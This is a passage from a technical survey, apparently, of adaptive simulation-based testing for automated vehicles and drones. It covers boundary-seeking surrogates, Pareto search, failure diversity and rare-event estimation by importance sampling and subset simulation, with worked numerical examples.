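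The team split the parameter space into 64 blocks and ran 640 scenarios in each of four rounds. After each round they fitted a neural network and gave more runs to blocks where it predicted badly or where the scores varied widely. They then started from 640 random points and moved each one in the direction that lowered the predicted score until the network predicted a collision. They estimated the boundary by fitting a smooth surface through the points where the prediction changed to a collision.

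The 2,560 runs, 4% of the total, were enough to classify 97.42% of the collisions correctly, with false alarms for 0.29% of the safe scenarios. Wang and colleagues could check this because they had also simulated all 64,000 scenarios. They did not report how well the same number of random runs would have done. With only three parameters, random runs might have done nearly as well. The surface missed 2.58% of the collisions, and these errors are more serious than false alarms because a maker who used the surface as the domain's limit would declare those scenarios safe.

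Wang and colleagues added a safety margin, which is wider where the score changes steeply. They also compared two driving models and found that one had a smaller safe area. The shape of the boundary helped them find a fault in that model's logic, which sometimes waited for both the gap and the speed difference to reach a threshold before braking hard.

Later methods extract more information from each run. *Make Full Use of Testing Information* (2025) trains two surrogates. One learns a safety measure from the vehicles' positions and speeds during the run, and the other learns to recognise risk from an overhead image of all their paths. The second then predicts the risk of untested scenarios on a fine grid. *AK-MCS-C2*, by Jaber, Chabridon and Mougeot, adds conformal prediction, which sets error limits from the surrogate's observed errors instead of assuming that they follow a normal distribution.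 This makes classification near the boundary more reliable.

### Boundaries blurred by chance

Random noise in the simulator turns the boundary into a band where the same case may pass or fail. Adaptive rules concentrate runs in this band, where each result is least reliable. *Upper and Lower Error Bounds for Active Learning* notes that earlier theory could prove an advantage over random sampling only when the noise rate was bounded, but in the middle of the band a case is about as likely to pass as to fail.

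Mullins measured the effect using artificial functions. As the band widened, the adaptive search lost its advantage over a Sobol sequence, until it was spreading its runs just as evenly. Rare random errors far from any boundary harmed the search more, because a single false failure among passes looks like a new boundary, and the search places more runs around it. Performance fell steeply as the error rate rose to 10%, though the search still did better than the Sobol sequence.

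When results vary between runs, the obvious remedy is to repeat the runs. In *Beyond Infraction Scores*, Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026) tested seven driving agents in CARLA, varying one quantity at a time, such as the width of a gap between two parked cars. For each agent, they estimated the probability of attempting the gap and the probability of passing without contact. They placed each boundary at the width where the corresponding probability is one half, and gave an interval that reflects the variation between runs.

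The two curves show behaviour that CARLA's usual score obscures. When the gap was too narrow, an agent that always drove into the cars averaged 52.2 points, while three that always stopped averaged 37.8 to 40.6, because the score rewards progress along the route. The agent TFv6 stopped attempting the gap as it narrowed, while the agent BridgeDrive attempted it at every width.

The width at which an agent passes half the time is a suitable boundary for comparing agents, but not for limiting an operational design domain, because the agent still fails half the time there. On the logistic curve that Bulat and colleagues fit, the agent has a 99% chance of a clean pass at a width 4.6/β beyond that boundary, where β is the curve's steepness. β is hard to estimate from only three runs per width, because an agent that hits the cars 30% of the time at some width still has a 34% chance of passing cleanly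 in all three.

### Failure regions the map leaves out

A surrogate can also be wrong where its estimated uncertainty is low. After the run at 12 m/s, the Gaussian process predicts a score of +34 at 10 m/s with a standard deviation of 3.3, and the straddle value there is −27. If a software fault made the brakes fail only between 10 and 11 m/s, this low value would steer the rule away from the fault. The rule explores only where the model's uncertainty is high, and the length scale of 8 m/s assumes that no fault is this narrow. Reserving some runs for random or evenly spread cases gives the tester a chance of finding such a fault, whatever the model predicts.

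U can also miss a small failure region because it only selects cases from the candidate list. If one case in a million fails, a random list of 100,000 has only about a 10% chance of containing a failure. *Extension of AK-MCS for the efficient computation of very small failure probabilities* replaces the random list with another way of proposing candidates, so the method can handle several failure regions with a combined probability as low as one in a billion.

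A model can still make errors after it has found a failure region. In *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026), a Gaussian process learned where a simulated drone fails. The failures were concentrated at low altitude, near the edge of the learned region, and some lay outside it.

### More parameters, more boundary

Seeking the boundary reduces the number of runs, but that number still grows with each added parameter. On a grid with 11 values per parameter, a simple boundary passes through roughly 11 cells with two parameters, 121 with three and 161,000 with six. With ten parameters it passes through more than two billion, and testing each cell once at a minute per run would take about 4,500 years. A surrogate can make many of these runs unnecessary if the boundary is smooth. Even so, the straddle rule needed twelve times as many runs with four parameters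 as it did on the smooth function with two, and the resulting map was less accurate.

Choosing each test also takes longer. Picheny and colleagues needed about a second per choice with two parameters and two minutes with six. They found that their criterion became inefficient above ten parameters because the integral was too hard to calculate accurately.

Testers often respond by mapping a slice of the parameter space, with most parameters fixed. Bulat and colleagues vary only one quantity per family of scenarios, and Wang and colleagues draw their operational design domain for one braking strength at a time. The map can be wrong once a fixed parameter changes, as can happen when a fixed design leaves out a factor. For example, with the obstacle at 50 m, the braking car begins to crash at only 18.1 m/s on a wet road.

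## Searching on several criteria and finding different kinds of failure

The methods described so far use one test score at a time, but most systems have to meet several requirements. A car must keep clear of pedestrians and cyclists, stop at red lights and still reach its destination. Combining the margins into one number can hide some of them, as when the boat's speed margin concealed how close it came to the moored ship. Awasthi and colleagues avoided this by alternating between two scores. Pareto methods keep all the scores separate throughout the search.

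### Dominance and the Pareto front

Suppose each run of a car is scored on its clearance from a pedestrian and its clearance from a cyclist, both in metres beyond the required minimum. Four runs have the scores A (1, 6), B (4, 4), C (6, 1) and D (5, 5). All four pass, but lower scores are closer to failure and therefore better for the search.

One case dominates another if it is at least as low on every score and lower on at least one. B dominates D because it is lower on both scores. No case dominates A, B or C, so these three form the Pareto front.

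The obvious alternative is to add the scores with weights and minimise the sum. If the pedestrian score has weight w and the cyclist score has weight 1 − w, the sums are

A: 6 − 5w  B: 4  C: 1 + 5w  D: 5

A beats B whenever w is above 0.4, and C beats B whenever w is below 0.6. Every weight meets at least one of these conditions, so B never has the best weighted sum. A tester could repeat the search with a hundred different weights and still not learn that the car can come fairly close to both people at once.

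Other formulas do pick B, such as minimising the larger of the two scores, which is 4 for B, 5 for D and 6 for A and C. But any single formula returns one kind of compromise, and the tester has to choose the formula before seeing the results. Dominance also avoids the problem of mixed units. It compares each score only with the same score in other runs, so measuring one distance in kilometres would leave the front unchanged.

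### NSGA-II step by step

A widely used Pareto method is NSGA-II, a genetic algorithm that Kalyanmoy Deb and colleagues introduced in 2000. It works as follows:

1. Generate a population of, say, 40 test cases, simulate them and record every score.
2. Sort the cases into fronts. The first front contains the cases that no other case dominates. Set these aside, and the cases that nothing remaining dominates form the second front, and so on.
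3. Calculate each case's crowding distance, which measures how far apart its neighbours in the same front are.
4. Choose parents by comparing random pairs. The case from the earlier front wins. If both are from the same front, the one with the larger crowding distance wins.
5. Combine the parameters of two parents and add small random changes. Repeat until there are 40 new cases, then simulate them.
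6. Pool the 80 old and new cases, sort them again, and keep the best 40, taking whole fronts in order. If the last front does not fit, keep its least crowded cases.
7. Return to step 3 until the budget is gone. Fifty generations of 40 cases use 2,000 simulations.

Adding a fifth case, E (2, 5), to the example shows what the crowding distance does. E dominates D and joins the first front between A and B. For each score, the algorithm divides the gap between a case's two neighbours by the range of that score in the front, then adds the results. E gets (4 − 1)/5 + (6 − 4)/5 = 1.0, and B gets (6 − 2)/5 + (5 − 1)/5 = 1.6. A and C are at the ends of the front and get an infinite distance, so the algorithm always selects them first. If only three places are left, it keeps A, B and C and drops E, which is the closest to its neighbours.

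*TESTNAV* (2026) measured how much Pareto search helps in finding combinations of disturbances that degrade a system's performance while changing its inputs as little as possible. On a problem with a broad Pareto front, it scored each method on how quickly it found the cases on the front, with higher scores meaning faster. Pareto search scored 0.704, a greedy search on one combined score got 0.557, and random search got 0.510. Trying every combination once in random order should give about 0.5, so the greedy search was barely better than having no guidance. Because the comparison measured how quickly methods found the front, it does not show whether Pareto search finds more failures.

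### One target for each requirement

Dominance becomes less useful as the number of criteria grows. If the scores are independent, one random case dominates another with probability 1/4 for two scores, but only about 1/1,000 for ten. Of 40 random cases, about four would be on the first front with two scores, and more than 38 would be with ten, so sorting into fronts would hardly separate good cases from bad ones. *Single and Multi-objective Test Cases Prioritization for Self-driving Cars in Virtual Environments* (2021), which used NSGA-II to put varied and quick tests first, notes that the algorithm performs best with two or three criteria.

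For a tester with ten requirements, finding one violation of each is usually more useful than finding every possible trade-off between them. Many-objective search therefore treats each requirement as a separate target. A well-known example is MOSA, which Annibale Panichella and colleagues developed in 2015 for testing ordinary software. For each requirement not yet violated, MOSA gives top rank to the test case with the lowest score on that requirement, regardless of its scores on the others. Once a case violates the requirement, MOSA archives it and uses the rest of its budget on the remaining requirements.

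In the example above, MOSA would give top rank to A for the pedestrian and C for the cyclist, while B would have to compete for the remaining places. *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events in DNN-based safety-critical systems* (2022) points out that MOSA also needs the tester to define a violation by setting a threshold for each score, such as the smallest acceptable distance to the vehicle in front. Because the search drops a requirement after one violation, it can miss other ways of violating it.

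SAMOTA, which Fitash Ul Haq, Donghwan Shin and Lionel Briand published in 2022, adds surrogate models to this approach. It fits surrogates for each requirement that no test has yet violated, then alternates between a global and a local search. The global search covers the whole parameter space and simulates the cases with the lowest predicted scores, along with those whose predictions are most uncertain. The local search fits separate surrogates around the worst cases found so far and searches nearby for lower scores. SAMOTA evaluates most candidates with the surrogates alone, without simulating them. In CARLA, it found violations by the driving system Pylot more effectively and efficiently than random search and many-objective methods without surrogates.

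### Bayesian optimisation with several scores

Bayesian optimisation can also keep scores separate, usually by fitting one Gaussian process to each. Its acquisition rule must then measure how much a new case would improve the whole front. This is usually done with the hypervolume, which *Reflections on Surrogate-Assisted Search-Based Testing* (2023) describes as the size of the space the front covers.

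With two scores, the hypervolume is the area between the front and a reference point that is worse for the search than any case of interest. If the reference point for the original four cases is (7, 7), A covers a rectangle of 6 × 1 = 6. B adds another 6 and C adds 3, for a total of 15. D adds nothing because its rectangle lies entirely inside B's. B contributes the most, even though no weighted sum picks it, because removing it would lose an area of 4, compared with 3 for A or C.

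Expected hypervolume improvement extends the expected improvement rule from a single score to several. It selects for simulation the candidate that would add the most area on average. If the surrogates predict that a candidate is equally likely to score (3, 3), which would add 5 to the area, or (5, 5), which would add nothing, its expected improvement is 2.5. A Gaussian process predicts a continuous range of outcomes, and the rule averages over that range in the same way.

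The reference point affects which cases the rule prefers. If it moves to (10, 10), removing either A or C reduces the hypervolume by 12, while removing B still reduces it by only 4, so extreme cases count for more. The time to calculate the hypervolume rises steeply with the number of scores.

### Why a Pareto front can miss most failures

D's zero contribution reveals a more basic problem. A Pareto method would discard D even if the car had failed in both B and D, and for different reasons. *Can Search-Based Testing with Pareto Optimization Effectively Cover Failure-Revealing Test Inputs?* (Sorokin, Safin and Nejati, 2024), the main study of this problem, argues that a Pareto front is not the set of failures. With two scores, the failures usually fill an area of the plane, but the front is only a curve. A search that converges on the curve can leave the rest of the area unexplored.

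The braking car example shows how much this can leave out. Suppose the tester wants low-speed crashes in which the car needed much more room to stop, and so minimises both the gap and the speed. At any speed, the gap is lowest when the obstacle is 20 m away, so the Pareto front is the edge of the rectangle at 20 m. The failure region includes crashes with the obstacle up to 71 m away, but a search that converged perfectly would end with only those at 20 m. For example, the crash at 28 m/s and 50 m scores −13, but it is dominated by the crash at the same speed and 20 m, which scores −43.

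The geometric argument is weaker when there are more criteria than parameters. For example, if a case has two parameters and its three scores are its distances from three fixed points, every case in the triangle between those points is on the front, so the front also fills an area. But most test problems have more parameters than criteria.

Sorokin and colleagues tested the argument on the valet parking system and digit classifier mentioned earlier. In the parking scenario, a hidden pedestrian walks into the car's path. The tests varied the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed and the moment the pedestrian starts walking. Each test was scored on how close the car came to the pedestrian and how fast it was going at that moment. A test failed if the car was both too close and too fast, and the team used three definitions of failure, from loose to strict.

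The team first ran a grid of 15,625 cases to find out where the failures were. Of these, 558 failed under the loosest definition and 62 under the strictest. Each search method then had 2,000 simulations and ten repeats. The team averaged the distance from each failing case on the grid to the nearest failure that the search had found. A low average means that the search covered the failure region well. The failure counts in the table come from one repeat, and the distances are averages over all ten.

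| Method | Failures found, loosest definition | Failures found, strictest definition | Average distance, loosest definition | Average distance, strictest definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSGA-II | 429 | 111 | 0.231 | 0.438 |
| NSGA-II with added variety | 137 | 69 | 0.153 | 0.313 |
| Random search | 89 | 10 | 0.073 | 0.272 |
| Particle swarm (OMOPSO) | 57 | 5 | 0.106 | 0.451 |

Under the loosest definition, NSGA-II found the most failures but had the worst coverage. Random search found about a fifth as many failures but covered the region best. The results were similar on the digits, where each method had 1,000 runs and random search covered the failures significantly better than all the others.

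Sorokin and colleagues counted every failure from the search, including those found on the way to the front that later generations dropped. NSGA-II's failures were still close together because it had bred most of them from one another.

NSGA-II found its first parking failure sooner than random search, after an average of 1.5 to 4.5 iterations compared with 5 to 10, depending on the definition of failure. The figure for random search under the loosest definition looks too high, though. About 3.6% of cases fail under that definition, so random search should need 28 runs on average, which is less than one generation of 40 runs.

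### Can a guided search cover failures better?

Random search did well in this experiment partly because failures were fairly common. Under the loosest definition of failure, its average distance was about a third of NSGA-II's. Under the strictest, it was still lower, but not statistically significantly so. If only one case in 100,000 failed, 2,000 random runs would find no failures 98% of the time, leaving no coverage to measure. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about mature systems with very rare failures.

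Another approach is to make the search more varied. Sorokin and colleagues tried this in the second version of NSGA-II in the table. They added a third score that rewards distance from earlier test cases, and in every generation they replaced the most dominated cases with random ones. This version closed about half the gap to random search on average, but it never covered the failures better than random search did.

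Two studies from 2026 had more success, although both tested language models instead of vehicles. *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026) gave each method two hours on five applications. Its search and random sampling both covered 78% of the different kinds of failure on average, but the search found substantially more failures. Random sampling had better coverage on two of the five applications.

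In *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026), guided search found about as many kinds of failure as random search when the models answered questions about a scene, and up to 3.6 times as many when they described it. Both studies grouped the failures into kinds and counted how many each method found. Unlike the measure Sorokin and colleagues used, this count does not reward a method for filling a failure region evenly.

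### Sorting failures into kinds

A developer who receives 429 failures needs to know how many different problems caused them. Testers usually answer this by clustering the failed runs. They choose a way to measure the difference between two runs, then use an algorithm to group runs that differ little from each other.

The choice of measure can change the groups. In *Clustering-based Criticality Analysis for Testing of Automated Driving Systems*, Schütt, Otten and Sax (2023) clustered about 400 runs of a car turning right at a crossroads while a truck and another car hid a pedestrian. They compared runs using dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses time so that two similar manoeuvres match even if one starts later. Comparing the distance between the car and the pedestrian produced two groups, one dangerous and one safe, while comparing a worst-case time to collision produced three.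 The groups based on the car's path met where the danger was highest, so a small change there could lead to a different manoeuvre.

*The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025) measures variety by the number of clusters that contain a failure and by entropy, which measures how evenly the failures are spread among the clusters. Suppose two searches each find 100 failures in four clusters, so they score the same on the first measure. One search finds 25 failures in each cluster, which gives the maximum entropy of 2 bits. The other finds 97 in one cluster and one in each of the rest, which gives only 0.24 bits.

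Some algorithms also need the number of clusters in advance, and a convenient choice can favour one method. Xu and colleagues therefore repeated their comparison with every number from 2 to 40. Their world model generally covered more clusters than the other surrogates. However, on DonkeyCar with the genetic algorithm, less accurate surrogates covered more clusters because their errors led the search away from failures already in the log.

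Clusters group runs by what happened, which does not always identify the cause. One software fault can cause both a late stop and a swerve, and two faults can cause the same late stop, so developers still have to examine examples from each cluster.

### Novelty search and archives

Clustering after the search cannot find kinds of failure that the search never reached. Novelty search, which Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley developed, looks for variety from the start and ignores the test score. It keeps an archive of earlier cases and favours new ones that are far from everything in it.

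In the braking example, the archive contains runs at 20 and 28 m/s, both with the obstacle at 50 m. The tester can next run either 29 m/s with the obstacle at 45 m or 11 m/s with the obstacle at 22 m. With each parameter measured as a share of its range, the first candidate is 0.08 from its nearest earlier run and the second is 0.57. Novelty search chooses the second because it is farther from the earlier runs, even though the first is much more likely to fail. Novelty search can also use distances between behaviours, such as how hard the car braked, instead of distances between parameters.

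Illumination search combines novelty with the test score. Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune described it in 2015, and the DeepHyperion method later used it to test neural networks. The tester picks a few interpretable features and divides their possible values into a grid of cells. Each cell stores the worst case found so far in its range of values, meaning the one with the lowest score. The algorithm takes a stored case, changes it slightly, simulates the new case and finds its cell. It keeps the new case if that cell is empty or if the new score is lower than the stored one.

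Suppose the braking car's grid has four speed bands and four distance bands. Seven of the 16 cells contain failures: one in each of the two slowest speed bands, two in the next and three in the fastest. A full archive would hold a failure from each of the seven. Each case is compared only with others in its cell, so the crash at 30 m/s and 20 m cannot replace a milder one at 15 m/s.

The archive can only separate kinds of failure that differ on the chosen features. If wet roads cause a second kind of crash and road surface is not a feature, both kinds fall into the same cells, where one can replace the other. Each added feature multiplies the number of cells, just as each added parameter multiplies the number of points in a grid, so six features with ten bands each make a million cells.

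### Particles that repel each other

Particle methods don't need cells. They move a group of points towards danger while pushing them apart. Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *From Particles to Perils*, used a version called Stein variational gradient descent to choose the starting positions of the traffic around a car. Each particle represents one road user's position and heading relative to the car under test. A model trained on earlier runs predicts how dangerous each starting position is. In every step, particle i moves in the direction

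φ(xᵢ) = (1/N) Σⱼ [k(xⱼ, xᵢ) gⱼ + β ∇k(xⱼ, xᵢ)]

Here N is the number of particles, gⱼ points towards higher predicted danger at particle j, and k is a kernel that is close to 1 for nearby particles. The second term uses the kernel's slope with respect to xⱼ to push particles apart, and β sets how strongly.

Suppose two particles are at 0 and 1 on a line, and the danger rises to the right with a slope of 1 at both. Suppose also that k is exp(−distance²) and β is 1. The attraction moves both particles 0.68 to the right. The repulsion moves the left one 0.37 to the left and the right one 0.37 to the right. The total moves are 0.32 and 1.05 to the right, which the algorithm multiplies by a small step size. Both particles move towards danger, and the gap between them grows.

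In this method, the particles that repel each other are road users in the same test, so repulsion spreads the traffic around the car but does not make one test different from the next. To make the tests differ, Liang and colleagues used adaptive random testing, which generates random candidates and picks the one farthest from all earlier tests. When they replaced it with plain random starts, the average distance between failing tests fell on every map, from 0.315–0.331 to 0.292–0.301, which is consistent with adaptive random testing making the tests more varied.

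The main experiment tested Apollo on four CARLA maps with 20 other road users, using 400 runs per map and four repeats. Failures included collisions, crossing a solid line, running a red light and standing still for more than 15 seconds despite a clear path. The table compares three ways of choosing the starting positions. In each case, a gradient-based method called KING, or a close copy of it, then steered the traffic. Map coverage is the share of the map's starting points that nearby road users occupied in failing tests.

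| Map | Failure rate: particles | Failure rate: genetic | Failure rate: random | Map coverage: particles | Map coverage: genetic | Map coverage: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town 1 (compact urban) | 23.1% | 20.7% | 21.0% | 31.2% | 25.5% | 25.3% |
| Town 4 (highway) | 18.3% | 14.4% | 15.2% | 20.5% | 15.5% | 15.2% |
| Town 7 (rural) | 30.1% | 27.3% | 26.1% | 79.7% | 59.2% | 75.2% |
| Town 10 (metropolitan) | 19.8% | 18.5% | 17.1% | 63.5% | 56.5% | 56.3% |

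The particle method had the highest failure rate and map coverage on every map, though the gains in coverage are more convincing than those in failure rate. Liang and colleagues report that it improved the failure rate by up to 27.68%, but that figure is relative to the weakest of three competing methods on one map, where the rate rose from 18.06% to 23.06%. Compared with random starts, the relative improvement was 10% to 21%. With only four repeats, that difference was statistically significant on two of the four maps, and on one of those the published confidence interval includes zero.

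The genetic starts were no better than random ones overall. They produced a lower failure rate on two maps and a higher one on the other two, and covered much less of the rural map. This agrees with what Sorokin and colleagues found on the parking system.

### Dynasto's two searches

Dynasto, which rewards a simulated vehicle for causing crashes only if it kept a safe distance, also combines two kinds of search. Humeniuk and colleagues allowed each method 4,000 runs. Dynasto uses the first 3,000 to train the vehicle to cause crashes. A genetic algorithm then uses the remaining 1,000 to replay the manoeuvres that caused those crashes while varying both cars' starting positions, lanes, headings and speeds. The system under test can still react differently in each replay.

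To group the failures, the team turned each run into a list of numbered events. For example, 6 means the other vehicle cut in ahead, 7 means it slowed down in the same lane, and 0 means nothing notable happened. The difference between two runs is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one list into the other. The lists 0, 6, 0, 7 and 0, 6, 7 differ by one deletion, so two runs with the same manoeuvres at slightly different times count as similar. An algorithm then linked each failure to its closest matches and searched for tightly connected groups.

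Dynasto found 60% to 70% more valid failures than the trained vehicle alone, and about 50% more kinds of failure. For each of the two driving controllers, around 200 distinct failures fell into about 12 groups. In many, the car under test changed lanes without enough room or failed to brake for the vehicle ahead. In one kind of failure, which occurred with only one of the controllers, the car moved to avoid the other vehicle and then changed lanes into it.

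Humeniuk and colleagues also replaced the genetic algorithm in the second step with random sampling. On one controller, the genetic algorithm found 31% more failures than random sampling did. But across both controllers it found only about 10% more kinds of failure, which was not a statistically significant difference. As in the parking study, guided search was much better at producing failures than at producing new kinds.

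The simulator was simple, with two lanes, one other vehicle and no cameras. The number of groups also depends on the team's settings, which they tuned on about 100 scenarios that they had already sorted into seven groups.

### What the tool competitions reward

Organizers of competitions between testing tools have to decide how much to reward variety in the failures found. *Pseudo-Random UAV Test Generation Using Low-Fidelity Path Simulator* (2025) describes a drone competition in which tools place obstacles to make a drone fly within 1.5 m of one. A tool that finds one successful layout could produce another near miss by moving an obstacle a few centimetres. The *SBFT Tool Competition 2023 Cyber Physical Systems Track* (2023) evaluated tools for testing self-driving cars on both the failures they exposed and how varied those failures were.

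The 2026 self-driving competition set a different task. Aryan, Birchler and colleagues (2026), in *SBFT Tool Competition 2026*, describe how tools had to put existing tests in an order that reveals failures early. The main score for a suite of n tests with m failures is

APFD = 1 − (sum of the failures' positions)/(n × m) + 1/(2n)

This score counts every failing test equally, whatever its cause, so it can rank tools in the opposite order from the one a tester interested in variety would want. Suppose three of ten tests fail. In two, the car leaves the road on a sharp bend, and in the third it drifts off a straight road. One tool puts the two bend failures first and second and the straight-road failure fifth. Another puts a bend failure first, the straight-road failure second and the other bend failure seventh. The first tool scores higher, although the second finds both kinds of failure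 sooner.

| Order | Positions of bend failures | Position of straight-road failure | Score counting every failure | Score counting each kind once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First tool | 1 and 2 | 5 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Second tool | 1 and 7 | 2 | 0.72 | 0.90 |

The first tool wins under the competition's formula, although the second finds both kinds of failure in two tests. The second would win if the formula counted each kind only once, but the organisers would then have to agree on what counts as a kind.

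The 2026 competition had only one entrant, ITEP4SDC, which averaged 0.79 compared with 0.50 for a random order. It also needed about half as much simulated time to reach the last failure. The tool failed to order 35,659 of the suites, so these averages cover only the other 5,941, about one in seven.

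## Estimating how often the system would fail in use

An adaptive campaign produces many failures because the tester steers the runs towards them. The share of runs that fail therefore depends on both the search and the system, which the wording in papers sometimes obscures. For example, *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) defines "failure rate" as the share of generated simulations that end in a collision. A high rate is considered good there because it means the method wastes few runs.

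### Weighting each failure

The failure rate in use also depends on the exposure distribution p(x), where x is a test case. The simplest way to estimate the failure probability P is to draw test cases at random from p and count the failures. With N runs, the standard error is about 1/√(NP) of the true value, so rarer failures need more runs for the same accuracy. *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles* (2019) calculates that a 1% error needs 10 million runs if P is 0.001. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) used this method on a simple simulated junction, where collecting some 5,000 failures took three weeks and about 800 million simulations.

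Importance sampling draws the test cases from another distribution, q(x), which favours dangerous cases, and then corrects for having done so. Let F(x) be 1 if the system fails and 0 if it passes. The estimate from n runs is

estimate = (1/n) × Σ F(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

The ratio p/q is the weight of a run. It is small for cases that the tester has run much more often than they occur in use.

Suppose a dangerous region makes up 0.001 of real operation, and the system fails in half of that region but nowhere else. The true failure rate is then 0.0005. The tester places half of 1,000 runs in the region and sees 250 failures, a raw failure rate of 25%. Because the region received 0.5 of the runs, each failure has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. The weighted estimate is 250 × 0.002/1,000 = 0.0005, which equals the true rate.

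The variance of the estimate is σ²/n, where

σ² = Σ F(x) × p(x)²/q(x) − P²

In the example, the sum is 0.0005 × 0.002 = 0.000001, and σ² is 0.00000075. The standard error after 1,000 runs is 0.000027, or about 5% of the true rate. Plain random sampling would need about 670,000 runs for the same standard error, and 1,000 such runs would have a 61% chance of including no failures.

The correction works only if the tester knows the probability of choosing each case and every case that can fail has some chance of being chosen. A genetic algorithm or a boundary rule such as the straddle rule doesn't provide these probabilities, so the tester cannot weight the failures it finds. Those failures can still help the tester design q for a separate set of runs.

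The ideal sampling distribution q would select only failing cases, in proportion to their exposure. Every weight would then equal the failure probability P, so one run would give the exact answer. But the tester would have to know P and the whole failure region beforehand to construct this q, so adaptive methods try to approximate it.

### Failures that the runs rarely reach

Suppose the system also fails in a second region that the tester does not know about, with an exposure of 0.0005, so the true failure rate is 0.001. The 500 runs outside the known region follow the exposure distribution, so on average only 0.25 of them fall in the second region. In the 78% of campaigns where none do, the estimate is about 0.0005, half the true value, and its standard error is still only 5%.

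In the other campaigns, at least one run hits the second region. That run's weight is about 2, a thousand times that of the other failures, so a single hit raises the estimate to 0.0025. The estimate is still unbiased, meaning that its average over many campaigns is correct. But a tester runs only one campaign, which will probably give too low an estimate.

Some error bounds account for unobserved failures. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* discusses several, including Hoeffding's inequality, which uses the largest possible weight instead of the observed spread. With a largest weight of about 2, it gives a 95% confidence upper bound of 0.078 on the failure rate. This bound is valid but more than 150 times the estimate.

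### The cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method learns q in rounds. The tester first draws runs from the exposure distribution and keeps the worst-scoring fraction, often 10%. The tester then chooses the next q from a family of distributions by finding the one that best fits these runs, with each run weighted by p/q. The rounds continue until all the runs kept are failures. The tester then draws new runs from the final q and computes the weighted estimate.

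Suppose a drone crashes in gusts from the right that exceed four standard deviations, and gusts follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero. About 32 flights in a million crash. The tester uses 1,000 flights per round and changes only the mean of the distribution. In the first round, the worst 100 flights have gusts above 1.3 standard deviations, with an average of 1.8, so the tester moves the mean to 1.8. In the next two rounds, the tester moves it to about 3.3 and then 4.2. About 59% of flights from the final distribution crash, and 1,000 of them give an estimate of the crash rate with a relative standard error of about 7%. This takes 4,000 runs in total, while plain sampling would need about 7 million for the same precision.

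*Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (2016) applied the method to cars, and Corso and colleagues note that it has also been used on aircraft collision-avoidance systems. In a much larger test, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues simulated a car among five others on a two-kilometre stretch of motorway (*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, 2018). They varied the vehicles' starting positions and speeds, along with 404 parameters of a neural network that imitated human drivers. A run counted as dangerous if the time to collision fell below a threshold.

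| Method | Runs to learn q | Runs to estimate | Dangerous runs per million, threshold 0.14 s | Dangerous runs per million, threshold 0.19 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | none | 1,300,000 | 12.4 ± 3.1 | 1,330 ± 32 |
| Plain sampling | none | 100,000 | 20 ± 14.1 | 1,320 ± 115 |
| Cross-entropy | 500,000 | 100,000 | 19.8 ± 8.9 | 1,080 ± 95 |

O'Kelly and colleagues report that their method produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous runs as plain sampling. With 100,000 estimation runs, its standard error at the lower threshold was 8.9, compared with 14.1 for the same number of plain runs. But the method used 600,000 runs including the learning runs, and that many plain runs would have had a standard error of about 4.5. The learning runs were easier to justify for a second driving system, which steered from camera images. With 20,000 learning runs and 50,000 estimation runs, the standard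 error at the strictest threshold was 18 per million, compared with 46 per million for 50,000 plain runs.

The cross-entropy estimates were also lower than the plain ones in seven of O'Kelly and colleagues' eight published comparisons, using the largest plain sample in each. At the 0.19 s threshold, the gap was about 2.5 standard errors. The comparisons are not independent because the thresholds overlap, but lower estimates would be expected if q rarely samples some of the dangerous cases.

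Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, proved that such an error can go undetected. In their example, failures lie on both sides of a normal distribution, but q is centred on one side. The estimate settles on the probability of failure on that side alone, and its apparent error is small.

Suppose a software fault also makes the drone crash in gusts from the left above three standard deviations. The true failure rate would then be 1,382 per million, but the final q has less than a one in a trillion chance of producing such a gust, so the estimate would remain 32 per million, 44 times too low. The first learning round has a 74% chance of including at least one crash caused by a gust from the left. One or two such crashes among the worst 100 flights barely move the mean, so testers should look at the failures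 from the learning rounds as well as the final estimate.

One precaution is to draw some runs from a much broader distribution. *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling* (2026) adds a Cauchy distribution, which produces extreme values far more often than a normal one. If a tenth of the drone's 1,000 flights came from a standard Cauchy distribution, about ten would have gusts from the left above three standard deviations, which would reveal the fault. With many parameters, the same number of broad runs would leave much larger gaps between the conditions tested.

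Arief and colleagues instead estimate an upper limit on the failure rate. They train a neural network to find a region that contains every failure, then use importance sampling to estimate the probability of that region. The result is guaranteed to be an upper limit only if any case more extreme than a failure also fails. The braking car meets this condition because more speed or less distance always makes its score worse, but a car that misses low obstacles only at close range and low speed doesn't meet it.

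### Subset simulation

Subset simulation splits one rare event into several more common ones. Siu-Kui Au and James Beck introduced it in 2001 to estimate how often structures fail. The method multiplies the probability of a fairly bad score by the probability of a worse score given that one, and so on down to failure:

P = P(S₁) × P(S₂ | S₁) × … × P(failure | S_L)

Here S₁ to S_L are increasingly strict conditions on the score. *SCARCE* (2026) gives 0.1 as the usual target for each conditional probability.

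For the drone without the software fault, the tester first simulates 1,000 ordinary flights. The worst 100 have gusts above 1.28 standard deviations. The tester makes small random changes to these to create 1,000 flights that all exceed 1.28 but otherwise follow the exposure distribution. The worst tenth of this group exceeds 2.33. Repeating the process twice raises the threshold to 3.09 and then 3.72. In a final group of flights that all exceed 3.72, 31.7% crash. The estimated crash probability is therefore 0.1⁴ × 0.317, or about 32 crashes per million flights.

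This takes about 5,000 runs. If all the runs were independent, the standard error would be about 20%. Plain sampling would need around 830,000 runs to match that. For a failure ten times rarer, this method would need one more group of 1,000 runs, while plain sampling would need ten times as many runs as before.

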